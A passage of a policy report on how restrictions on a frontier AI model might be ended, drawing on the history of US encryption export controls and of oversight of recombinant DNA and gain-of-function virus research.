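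The White House has so far preferred to rely on promises from developers. On 30 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Audits could produce good evidence for ending a restriction, but users who are denied access can't enforce the commitment because it is only morally binding.

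### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and judges which models meet it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. It also proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors of the evaluation standards, leaving the final decision to government agencies.

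These centres already have secure buildings and staff who understand both AI and hacking. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers such as Anthropic, whose models they would test. However, the ones the federation names work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would not be independent of the agency whose judgement they were checking. A centre that answers to another department, or a foreign body such as AISI, would be a better check on the NSA, although the government would be slower to trust it with classified material.

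Google has proposed a separate body, supported by industry and overseen by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. Its weakness would be that the companies it checked would also be supporting it.

Publishing the criteria for partners is the easier reform, and it would also help with ending restrictions. If the criteria say that water system operators qualify, those operators can apply, and outsiders can count how many have been admitted. Once nearly everyone with a defensive use qualifies, it is hard to argue that a restriction still protects a scarce capability.

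### Countries left outside

Lutnick's order shut out all foreigners, including allies, on the same terms. RUSI's Hurel notes that Trump signed his executive order on the day Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to more than 15 countries. Ten days later, those countries learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. Unlike an American hospital, a French hospital that lost access would have no US senators representing it to whom it could complain.

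Hurel doesn't object to governments inspecting models first. She contrasts the American arrangement with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand information from developers, evaluate their models and bring in independent experts, but under a published law. She proposes published criteria, some recourse for those denied access, and time limits on access arrangements.

She also expects excluded countries to look elsewhere. Britain and the EU are already putting money and political effort into their own AI, and other countries can build on Chinese open-weight models, as Singapore's national programme has done with Alibaba's Qwen. If she is right, cutting off allies increases demand for the models that make an American restriction pointless. It is too early to say how large this effect is, since governments were talking about AI sovereignty long before June.

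### What to ask of any decider

A security firm may object that a restriction has lasted too long, while a power company that hasn't finished patching may object that it is about to end too soon. In June 2026 there was nowhere to take either objection. Anthropic instead published a statement and sent a founder to see Lutnick, and a group of technology and security executives signed an open letter.

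An appeal also has to be quick, because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. By early November, Protect Democracy had spent three months trying to get the text of the framework. An appeal that took as long could outlast the reason for the restriction.

The checklist applies to a developer as much as to a government. The time limits are suggestions.

| What to ask for | A workable minimum | What happened with the June order |
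|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Anyone can read which models and users the restriction covers and what would end it; test questions may stay secret | The government published no criteria, and no list of approved organisations |
| Written reasons | The affected company gets them at once, and the public gets a version within 14 days or once the flaw is fixed | Lutnick's letter gave no details, and Anthropic said it got evidence only verbally |
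| A deadline for decisions | The decider answers a request to end the restriction within 14 days, or the restriction lapses | Lutnick set no deadline, though he withdrew the order after 18 days |
| A route of appeal | Someone who took no part in the decision, and who may see classified evidence, rules within 30 days | Anthropic negotiated with the department that had issued the order |
| Disclosure of interests | The decider, the assessor and whoever supplied the evidence declare contracts, investments and disputes involving the developer | The government was fighting Anthropic in court, and Amazon, which reported the bypass, both sells Anthropic's models and builds its own |

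## How United States encryption export controls were relaxed

The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about fifty years, then dropped most of the restrictions between 1998 and 2000. Officials had to settle much the same questions as someone ending a restriction on an AI model, and they settled very few in advance. These questions included what the limit should measure, whether foreign products count, and what happens when a permission expires.

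### Key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. A key's length is the number of bits (zeros and ones) in it. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try possible keys until one works, and each added bit doubles the number of keys to try.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in January 1996 with one $83,000 computer, which could have tried every such key in 15 days. Trying every 56-bit key at that speed would have taken about 2,750 years.

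### From munition to ordinary export

After the Second World War nearly all encryption was military, and the government classed it with weapons. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that each export needed its own licence, which named the final customer, and that officials could refuse the licence even if the customer would buy something equivalent elsewhere. This was tolerable for cipher machines but unworkable for software that passed through several resellers.

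By the early 1990s, American companies wanted to build encryption into everyday programs. Representative Mel Levine introduced a bill to free all commercially available encryption from export controls, and on 17 July 1992 the government agreed to a compromise with the software industry, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). Companies could now export mass-market software that used either of two approved ciphers, with keys of up to 40 bits. They still couldn't export such software with the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has a 56-bit key. Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* quoted an engineer who thought a few hundred workstations could break the 40-bit version in a day. The National Research Council later found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and concluded that it was probably a political compromise.

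In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, a device with a stronger 80-bit cipher, on condition that federal agencies held copies of the keys, but hardly anyone wanted it.

The National Research Council published its report, which Congress had requested, in 1996. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had received security clearances. The committee recommended that the government relax the controls progressively without eliminating them. Tech Monitor reported that the committee wanted DES to become easy to export at once, and the limit on easily exported encryption to rise periodically after that as technology evolved.

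On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered non-military encryption moved from the State Department's list of munitions to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods (White House, *Encryption Export Policy*, 1996). This looked like a large concession because most goods on the Commerce list had protections that munitions lacked. Officials had to decide licence applications within 120 days, review the list periodically and consider foreign availability, and a company could challenge a decision before a judge.

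But Clinton exempted encryption from the rules on foreign availability. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) quotes his reasons: exports might do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and the government couldn't discuss the facts in public or in court without revealing secrets. So when encryption moved to the more lenient list, the rules most likely to end the restriction didn't apply to it.

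The new regulations also allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, which would let officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Each company had to submit a business plan and show progress every six months to keep its permission. Senator Patrick Leahy had warned that this "smacks of the government trying to control the marketplace", a remark he repeated two years later in *Administration's Updated Encryption Policy* (1998).

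More than 60 companies submitted plans. On 16 September 1998 the government gave up on the bargain and allowed 56-bit exports to every country except seven that it accused of supporting terrorism, according to the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998). Each product needed only one technical review. Companies could export encryption of any strength to some customers, including the foreign subsidiaries of American firms and, in 45 countries, insurers, health organisations and online merchants.

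The main relaxation took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to sell encryption of any key length, after a review, to any non-government customer outside the seven countries the US designated as state sponsors of terrorism. Companies could also sell "retail" products, roughly those sold widely and with little customisation, to foreign governments.

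### An expiry date on the permission

The 1996 rule's permission to export 56-bit products was set to expire on 31 December 1998. If nobody had acted, the restriction would have become tighter, because companies would have lost the right to sell those products to new customers.

The deadline did affect when the next rule came out. The Commerce Department published the regulations carrying out the September policy on the last day of the two-year period, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Correction to Encryption Items* (1999). Officials could hardly ignore the deadline, because if they had done nothing, dozens of companies that had cooperated with them would have lost a product.

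The deadline was only a minor cause of the looser rules, since the government could have extended the same bargain for another two years. If customers had been less insistent, the same deadline might have left exporters worse off. It had nothing to do with the much larger change in 2000.

The government made several other commitments in advance, and these varied a good deal in how much they bound it.

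| Commitment | What it required | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992: meetings twice a year | Officials would hear industry's requests for looser rules | No significant change for four years |
| 1996: permission ends on 31 December 1998 | Companies would lose the permission unless officials acted | A more generous rule on the same day |
| September 1998: review within a year | Officials would consider further changes | A broad liberalisation, announced exactly a year later |
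| January 2000: response to European decontrol | Officials would keep American exporters from being disadvantaged | New rules within months of Europe's decision |
| January 2000: 30-day limit on reviews | A company could ship to non-government customers if it had heard nothing | In October 2000, no wait at all for 23 countries |

The promise about Europe worked most like a trigger because it named an event that anyone could observe, though it was vague about what the government would do. In June 2000 the European Union (EU) announced the end of export controls on encryption among its members and close partners. The White House announced a matching change on 17 July, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* put it into effect in October for the EU and eight other countries.

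The 30-day rule is also worth copying, because it let exporters ship if officials didn't respond in time. One weakness was that the bureau could suspend the right to ship if it thought a review was "not proceeding in an appropriate fashion", a phrase it didn't define.

The review promised in 1998 did not require the government to relax the controls, though the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) presents the liberalisation as the result of that review. Outside pressure is needed to explain why officials didn't keep the existing policy.

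### Foreign products

On 10 June 1999, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues published the best-known count of foreign encryption, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in an earlier version of the survey from December 1997. They summarised their findings for Congress the same day, three months before the government announced the main liberalisation. According to the university's own page, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, the work "arguably" led to changes in the controls.

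The count of 805 products overstates what a foreign customer could get. The researchers could confirm ciphers stronger than DES in only 167 of them. They found most of the new entries by searching the web, and they were partly funded by Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) recall in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* that the dispute over the controls prompted the earlier survey.

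Some of the products were also bad. When the National Research Council examined brochures and manuals collected for an earlier version of the survey, it found a British product that accepted keys a single character long. The council had no reason to think that comparable American products were better. Most customers also wanted encryption built into a browser or a database rather than a separate security product, and browsers and databases came mostly from American companies. A government study in 1996 had found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption.

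The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within about four years it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Its customers had clearly accepted a foreign product as a substitute. This makes Brokat better evidence than the total number of foreign products, because a product's existence proves little about whether customers will accept it.

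Foreign availability alone can't have ended the controls, because researchers had already counted hundreds of foreign products by 1996, when Clinton decided that the controls could continue despite them. The government also tried to reduce the foreign supply. In 1998 it persuaded the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But each country decided how to apply the agreement. Europeans then learned more about Echelon, a network the United States and its allies used to intercept commercial communications, and European governments lost interest in helping to keep encryption weak.

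### Keys that became easier to break

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a 56-bit DES key in about 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The group took on the project because it was interested in "the politics of decryption", according to its *Cracking DES* (1999). Bradner (1999) reported that early the next year the machine and 100,000 personal computers together found another key in less than 23 hours.

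In 1998 the Commerce Department made 56-bit products easy to export. Within weeks it proposed that the government stop using DES, a 56-bit cipher it no longer trusted, except in older systems. Diffie and Landau called the export change "too little, too late", because customers had come to expect 128 bits.

A limit that rose automatically, as the National Research Council had wanted, might have avoided this, but only if it tracked the strength of foreign products rather than the price of computing power. Suppose the government had tried to keep the cost of breaking exported encryption constant while the price of computing power halved every 18 months. It would have added one bit to the permitted key length every 18 months. The limit would have risen from 40 bits in 1992 to 44 in 1998, and would not have reached 56 until 2016. That would have satisfied eavesdroppers, but customers were comparing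 American software with foreign products that already used 128-bit keys.

By 1998 the government could allow exports of 56-bit encryption without losing much, because computers had become fast enough to search through the keys. Faster computers don't explain why it dropped limits on key length a year later, since no computer could search through 128-bit keys.

### The courts

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley when the dispute began, wanted to publish the code of a new cipher on the internet. He refused to apply for a licence and argued that requiring one violated his freedom of speech. The government replied that it controlled code because of what the code could do, regardless of what information it might convey.

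Bernstein won in the district court and again, in May 1999, before a panel of three appeals judges. The appeals court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. After the new regulations appeared, the government asked the court to treat the case as moot, and the court agreed. According to Diffie and Landau, officials had feared that the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code altogether.

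Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case and lost in the district court in 1998. In April 2000 an appeals court decided that source code is protected speech, but the controls had been relaxed three months earlier, so the ruling can't have caused the change.

Bernstein's case probably influenced the rule on published code. From January 2000, anyone could put freely available encryption source code on the internet without a review, as long as they told the Commerce Department where it was. This resolved most of his complaints before a higher court could rule on them. However, there is no direct evidence that the lawsuit was the reason for the change, and the department referred to the growth of open-source software.

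### Congress and electronic commerce

A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could sell stronger encryption at home, but marketing and supporting two versions cost more than one, so many companies sold the weak version everywhere. Netscape, for example, put only its weaker browser on the internet, because foreigners could download anything posted there, and far more Americans used that version than the stronger one sold in shops. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes this as a deliberate use of export rules to influence what Americans bought, since the government couldn't restrict encryption inside the United States.

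The controls mattered more once people began to shop and bank online. In 1996 members of Congress began introducing a new series of bills to loosen them, but none had close to enough votes to override a veto. By the summer of 1999 five House committees had approved versions of one of these bills, the SAFE Act, although two had rewritten it to preserve controls. The bill was on its way to the full House when the administration announced that it would make similar changes itself.

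Diffie and Landau think the administration gave in to avoid a law that would have taken the decision away from it. They add that Vice President Al Gore, who made the announcement, was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley. Congress took no further action on SAFE or a Senate bill called PROTECT, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

PROTECT contained a sunset condition tied to the Advanced Encryption Standard, the cipher the government was then selecting to replace DES. Under the bill, products as strong as the new standard would have become freely exportable when the government adopted it, or on 1 January 2002 if it had not done so by then. The government adopted the standard on 26 November 2001, so the bill would have lifted the restriction five weeks before the deadline. The restriction had in fact ended nearly two years earlier.

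The threat of a law best explains why the government relaxed the controls in 1999. Foreign products, broken keys and Bernstein's victory all gave Congress better arguments, but the first two had been around for a while without leading to a general relaxation. By 1999, however, a large industry was losing money and had found enough votes in Congress to make the threat credible.

### The case for delay

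The security agencies never expected to keep strong encryption from the world forever. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that their ability to intercept messages would inevitably decline. They aimed to delay this decline, and there is decent evidence that they succeeded. American companies dominated the market, foreign companies had not filled the gap left by export controls, and much of the traffic the agencies intercepted in the mid-1990s was still unencrypted.

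Even weak encryption would have hindered intelligence agencies if enough people had used it. An interception system has a fraction of a second to filter each message before recording or discarding it. If a few per cent of all messages are encrypted, even with 40-bit keys, the system can no longer select which ones to record, and its storage fills up.

The controls did not affect major powers, which built their own ciphers. The National Research Council also pointed out that few people used encryption in the United States either, so much of the controls' apparent success abroad may have been due to indifference to security. Outsiders can't put a value on the intelligence that the delay preserved, because it's secret. But most members of the council's committee had security clearances, and the committee still concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

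The delay was probably justified into the early 1990s, when few businesses needed encryption. Once they did need it, the delay did more harm than good. The agencies also used the time poorly. If they knew that interception would get harder, they could have spent those years preparing the police for it. Instead, the government spent much of the decade on Clipper and key recovery, and the White House waited until 1998 to announce its support for an FBI centre to help police keep up with new technology.

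### What the controls left behind

The January 2000 rule still required a licence for many sales to foreign governments, a technical review of most new products and reports on some exports. The government reduced these requirements several times over the next two decades, but it kept the requirement to email a notice about most published source code until March 2021. Diffie and Landau had pointed out long before that the notices served little purpose, since the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. The requirement may have lasted 21 years because sending one email was too small a burden for anybody to campaign against.

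Weak code also remained in use after the controls were relaxed, and it did more damage. The 1992 compromise had limited encryption keys to 40 bits, and the public keys that two computers used to agree on them to 512 bits. Public-key ciphers need much longer keys for the same strength. Many web servers and browsers kept this "export-grade" mode to communicate with old products, even though American law had not required anyone to support it since 2000. In 2015 researchers published two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which somebody positioned between a user and a website tricks the two computers into using the weak mode. For FREAK, breaking the 512-bit key took hours and about $100 of rented computing power.

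DES was just as hard to get rid of. Kelly (2006) found in *Security Implications of Using the Data Encryption Standard (DES)* that designers were still supporting it in new applications after the government had replaced it.

An AI developer can remove leftover safeguards more easily, because it can take a classifier off its own servers in a day, but it still has to remember to do so. For example, Anthropic's practice of storing Fable traffic for 30 days could easily outlast the reason for it. An exit condition should list the duties and safeguards that end with the restriction.

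### How far encryption resembles AI

The resemblance is closest for open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because nobody can recall their weights after release. In the early 1990s the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote an email encryption program called PGP, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and it spread around the world until nobody could have recalled it. A grand jury investigated him for more than a year before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT's publishing house printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government didn't challenge it.

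By contrast, the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Restrictions on a hosted model can also remain effective longer than the encryption controls did, because users can't copy the model and pass it on unless someone steals the weights.

Encryption strength was easier to measure than a model's hacking skill. Anyone could calculate how much harder a 56-bit key was to guess than a 40-bit one, while experts disagree about whether one model's hacking skill matches another's. Encryption also mostly protects the person who uses it, and the agencies feared losing the ability to monitor their targets, whereas a model that writes exploits can be used to attack somebody directly. So although the United States relaxed controls on encryption without an obvious disaster, that is weak evidence that it would be safe to do the same for exploit writing.

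The politics of restricting AI models are also different. Like the satellite companies, the software companies under the encryption controls were losing sales, and they had the money to lobby for years. No one funds surveys or lobbies for a bill on behalf of the small firms and individuals shut out of an AI model.

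## How oversight of hazardous biology was relaxed, paused and renewed

In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They accepted strict rules in 1976, most of which no longer applied by 1982. Scientists who alter dangerous viruses also stopped voluntarily in 2012. Since then the American government has halted some of their work twice and rewritten their rules several times. Dozens of projects were still on hold in November 2026.

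### The recombinant DNA moratorium

By 1973 biologists could splice a gene from another organism into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*, which then copied it. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and nobody knew what would happen if bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus got into people.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The moratorium had two alternative sunset conditions. It was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new organisms from spreading. To help meet these conditions, Berg's group called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research,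 to set up an advisory committee.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in the last week of February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. They knew little more about the hazards than Berg had known the previous July, but they had a better idea of how to contain them. The moratorium therefore ended after seven months under its second condition, which concerned containment.

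NIH turned the Asilomar agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1, an ordinary laboratory where people worked carefully, to P4, a sealed one with airlocks and filtered air. They also graded the bacteria. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, K-12. EK2 was a version so weakened that no more than one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 was a weakened version whose weakness had been confirmed by tests in animals or people. To splice most primate DNA into bacteria, for example, a researcher needed either a P3 laboratory with EK3 bacteria or a P4 laboratory with EK2. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment outright.

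### Why those rules could relax

The evidence soon began to favour looser rules. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that researchers could not accidentally turn K-12 into an epidemic strain, because it had lost the ability to settle in the gut after decades in the laboratory. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and feeding the bacteria to mice in a P4 laboratory. None of the mice became infected. Injections of some of the spliced DNA did infect mice, but far less efficiently than the virus does.

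| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| June 1976 | First guidelines, with strict levels and some outright bans |
| January 1979 | Lower levels for many experiments, and several classes exempt |
| January 1980 | Most work with K-12 drops to the lowest level |
| April 1982 | The remaining bans become cases for the committee to review |
| April 2019 | NIH ends the committee's last role in reviewing individual experiments |

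The graded levels made it easy to relax the rules in small steps. Moving an experiment from P3 to P2 required evidence only about that experiment, so nobody had to declare the whole field safe. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had set up in October 1974, also made this easier because it met regularly and could recommend new classifications without waiting for a law. From the end of 1978, about a third of its members came from outside the science, and NIH published major changes for comment before making them.

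The rules also survived a period of public alarm. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT in the summer of 1976 and allowed it early the next year after a panel of residents studied the question. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA and passed none of them.

The historian Susan Wright has argued that the evidence was thinner than this account suggests, and that commercial interest and fear of foreign competition drove much of the relaxation of the rules. She has a point, since the mouse experiments covered only one virus and one species of bacterium, and companies were already using engineered bacteria to make human insulin. Business pressure probably explains the speed of the change. But nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of work in the decades since, so the committee seems to have been right about the risk.

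The committee itself lasted longer, and in the 1980s it began reviewing trials of gene therapy in people. In 2013 an expert panel told NIH that most of these trials no longer needed the committee's review because other regulators already reviewed them, but the committee kept this role until April 2019. It then got a new name and a broader brief on emerging technologies.

The guidelines are still in force after fifty years. On 19 August 2026, NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards "while removing red tape for low-risk research" (*Request for Comment*, 2026). The current guidelines apply based on the method scientists use, so they can exclude an unmodified germ that causes a serious disease and may include a harmless engineered bacterium. The draft would cover both engineered and unmodified organisms where there is a known or potential risk to human health,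 and would set the level of review by risk.

The draft also sets a time limit on some approvals. NIH's comparison of the two sets of rules (2026) shows that each institution would have to give a written assurance that it will comply, which would last four years. As in the 1996 encryption rule, the time limit applies to the permission, and the policy itself would have no end date.

### Two papers on bird flu

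Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) traces the present dispute to two NIH-funded projects on the bird flu virus H5N1. The virus had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them caught it from birds. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each reported making a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research.

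In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the American government, recommended that the two teams publish their conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The government was to find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need for them. This would have been a trusted access programme for the two papers, but it never opened.

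Someone would have had to decide who qualified for access in every country with bird flu, and then stop hundreds of readers from passing the details on. Officials also had to consider export law and the Freedom of Information Act, which complicated sharing a document with some outsiders but not others. Flu experts who met at the World Health Organization in Geneva in February 2012 concluded that a workable scheme could not be set up soon, and favoured full publication after a delay.

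The advisory board changed its mind at the end of March, a little over three months after its first recommendation. It had reviewed revised versions of the papers, which made clear, among other things, that Fouchier's virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. The board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers were published by the end of June.

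Practical difficulties mattered at least as much to the reversal as the case for openness, which some accounts credit. Restricting access to vetted readers requires someone to vet them, and nobody had arranged that before the dispute began. AI developers have an advantage because they can let a vetted scientist use a hosted model without handing over a file that the scientist could forward.

Meanwhile, 39 of the researchers had announced a voluntary 60-day halt, on 20 January 2012, to work on making H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits and to let governments review their rules, but 60 days was far too short for that. The halt lasted until January 2013, and even then researchers working in the United States or with American funding had to wait for new rules. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reported at the time that the government released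 two documents on 21 February.

In March 2012, the United States had already adopted a broader policy on dual-use research with certain dangerous germs and toxins. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the government could classify the research or stop funding it if reviewers thought milder measures would not be enough.

### Pauses that ended with a document

A series of accidents reopened the question in 2014. A laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out anthrax bacteria that its staff wrongly believed were dead, and workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but in October the White House paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters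 to 14 institutions about work it thought the pause covered.

The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy. Officials commissioned a long assessment of risks and benefits and issued guidance to agencies in January 2017. They lifted the pause that December, after 38 months, when the Department of Health and Human Services set up its own review system.

Under the new system, a department panel reviewed proposals to create or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Reason (2025) reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments, partly because the agencies funding the research decided which proposals to send it, and that it let almost all of those experiments go ahead unchanged. No other department published a review process.

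The weakness of this arrangement became a political issue after Covid-19. NIH had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in which researchers gave a bat coronavirus the spike proteins of other coronaviruses. Critics thought this belonged under the 2014 pause and the 2017 review. NIH concluded that it met the criteria for neither, and its defenders said the altered virus had gained nothing, since the original could already infect human cells. The dispute shows what can go wrong when a funder classifies its own projects, because few people outside NIH were inclined to trust its conclusion. It doesn't show that the research caused the pandemic, whose origin is still unsettled.

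In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that would merge the two review systems and cover more experiments. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports this, and adds that the policy covered fewer experiments than an earlier proposal that many scientists had disliked. Institutions had a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order telling his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days.

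The same order halted research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function. NIH's *Implementation Update*, issued two days later, presented the halt as temporary, until the new policy was in place. In July the Congressional Research Service (2025) said it was unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. That month 40 organisations wrote to NIH's director to object that the agency had suspended dozens of grants, including some for work "long recognized as essential to public health" (ASM (2025), the former American Society for Microbiology).

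The 120-day deadline for a new policy passed on 2 September 2025. The U.S. Government released *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) 321 days late, on 20 July 2026. It keeps the halt in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and a new review body exists. The policy allows 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still showed the suspended work as paused and recorded no NIH guidance on the policy.

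| Restriction | When it was supposed to end | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' halt, January 2012 | After 60 days | After about a year, and later for American-funded work |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | When the government adopted a new policy | After 38 months |
| Suspension, May 2025 | When a new policy, due in 120 days, was in place | Still in force after 18 months |

The two government pauses were to last until officials finished a document. Unlike the 1974 moratorium, neither had a condition for ending that new evidence could meet. A deadline for the document didn't help, because the pause continued when officials missed it. Officials lost nothing by being late, but scientists could lose staff, animals and years of work while they waited.

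### What the 2026 policy restricts

The U.S. Government policy bans federal money for some work on microbes, toxins and other biological agents. The ban applies if the work aims at, produces or substantially risks producing any of seven outcomes, and if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, and bringing back an extinct agent. The policy also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules.

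If research only might produce one of these outcomes, an independent body must review it first. That body may take about 90 days to review a proposal, and it must report on its recommendations every year. It can also audit up to a quarter of the cases where scientists declared their work raised no concern. A scientist who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results can lose federal research money for up to five years.

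Taking the first judgment away from the funding agencies improves on the 2017 system, but the categories are a problem. Scientists alter which tissues a microbe infects for many ordinary reasons, so much depends on whether the result "could" do serious harm. The policy defines potential as a "non-trivial likelihood", as judged by relevant experts, without giving a number.

The government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls the result "a single, clear standard". Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of this research, disagreed. He said the policy's possible effects ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). If a supporter of regulation can't tell how strict a rule will be in practice, a laboratory deciding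 whether to apply for a grant is unlikely to know either.

Officials seem to have suspended too wide a range of projects. There were 40 suspended projects in July, and about half concerned tuberculosis, according to a Chinese translation of Reardon's article on the news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it with antibiotics, so scientists don't normally consider it a likely cause of a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and didn't use a pathogen directly.

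The policy also has no equivalent of the committee that kept moving recombinant DNA experiments down a level. The new body's job is to make sure research stays outside the banned category, and it can't decide that a banned experiment has turned out to be safe. Agencies may suggest changes to the oversight process in their annual reports, and the White House science office must review the policy at least every four years, but no part of the policy lapses if the review leaves it unchanged.

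### Why the two histories diverged

The most important difference is that experiments could do more to settle fears about recombinant DNA than fears about enhanced flu viruses. People feared that ordinary laboratory bacteria would become dangerous when they carried foreign genes. Scientists could test this on mice in a sealed room, and because so much of the field used the same weak strain, a reassuring result applied to many experiments at once. But nobody can ethically test whether an enhanced flu virus would spread among humans. Ferret experiments give a hint, but a worrying result makes the virus more frightening without showing how it would behave in people.

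A good safety record doesn't settle it either. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied the next year with an estimate more than a million times lower. If 20 laboratories did the work for 15 years, or 300 laboratory-years, the chance of no pandemic would be about 74 per cent at Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher figure and 97 per cent at their lower one. On Fouchier's estimate, it would be practically certain that no pandemic would follow. Ruling out even the higher figure with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic.

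Better data on accidents would narrow the range, but the data are poor. Laboratories report incidents to different agencies under different rules, some don't report them externally at all, and no single body collects them all. The Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers doubt that any assessment could reliably show whether the risks of this work outweigh the benefits. Others answer that people in other fields routinely make such assessments with incomplete data. Officials do have to decide somehow, but an assessment full of guesses is unlikely to persuade anyone to lift a restriction.

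The two fields also had different luck. No outbreak followed the relaxation of the recombinant DNA rules, so each step made the next one easier. Virologists faced the accidents of 2014, for which they weren't responsible, and then a pandemic that the majority of a House subcommittee concluded in 2024 had probably come from a laboratory or research accident. The subcommittee's minority thought a natural origin was just as open a possibility. After that, an official who relaxes the rules takes a personal risk, even if the evidence about a particular experiment is good.

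The cases also differed in how many people wanted the rules relaxed. Thousands of biologists and a new industry wanted to use recombinant DNA, while the 2014 pause affected 14 institutions. The 2026 ban has drawn more opposition because it is broader, and ASM (2026) warned that stopping some of the research it covers would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Hardly anyone would have had a reason to object if officials had restricted only the most dangerous experiments.

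### Whether the control is ossified

Nothing learned since 2011 has disproved the original reason for the virus rules, so their survival alone does not show that they have outlived their purpose. The fear was that a virus altered to spread between people might escape, or that someone might copy it from a published paper, and start a pandemic that nobody could stop. Covid-19, whatever its origin, showed how much harm a new virus can do even when far fewer than 60 per cent of patients die. The general argument for permanently restricting some biological abilities is strongest in cases like this.

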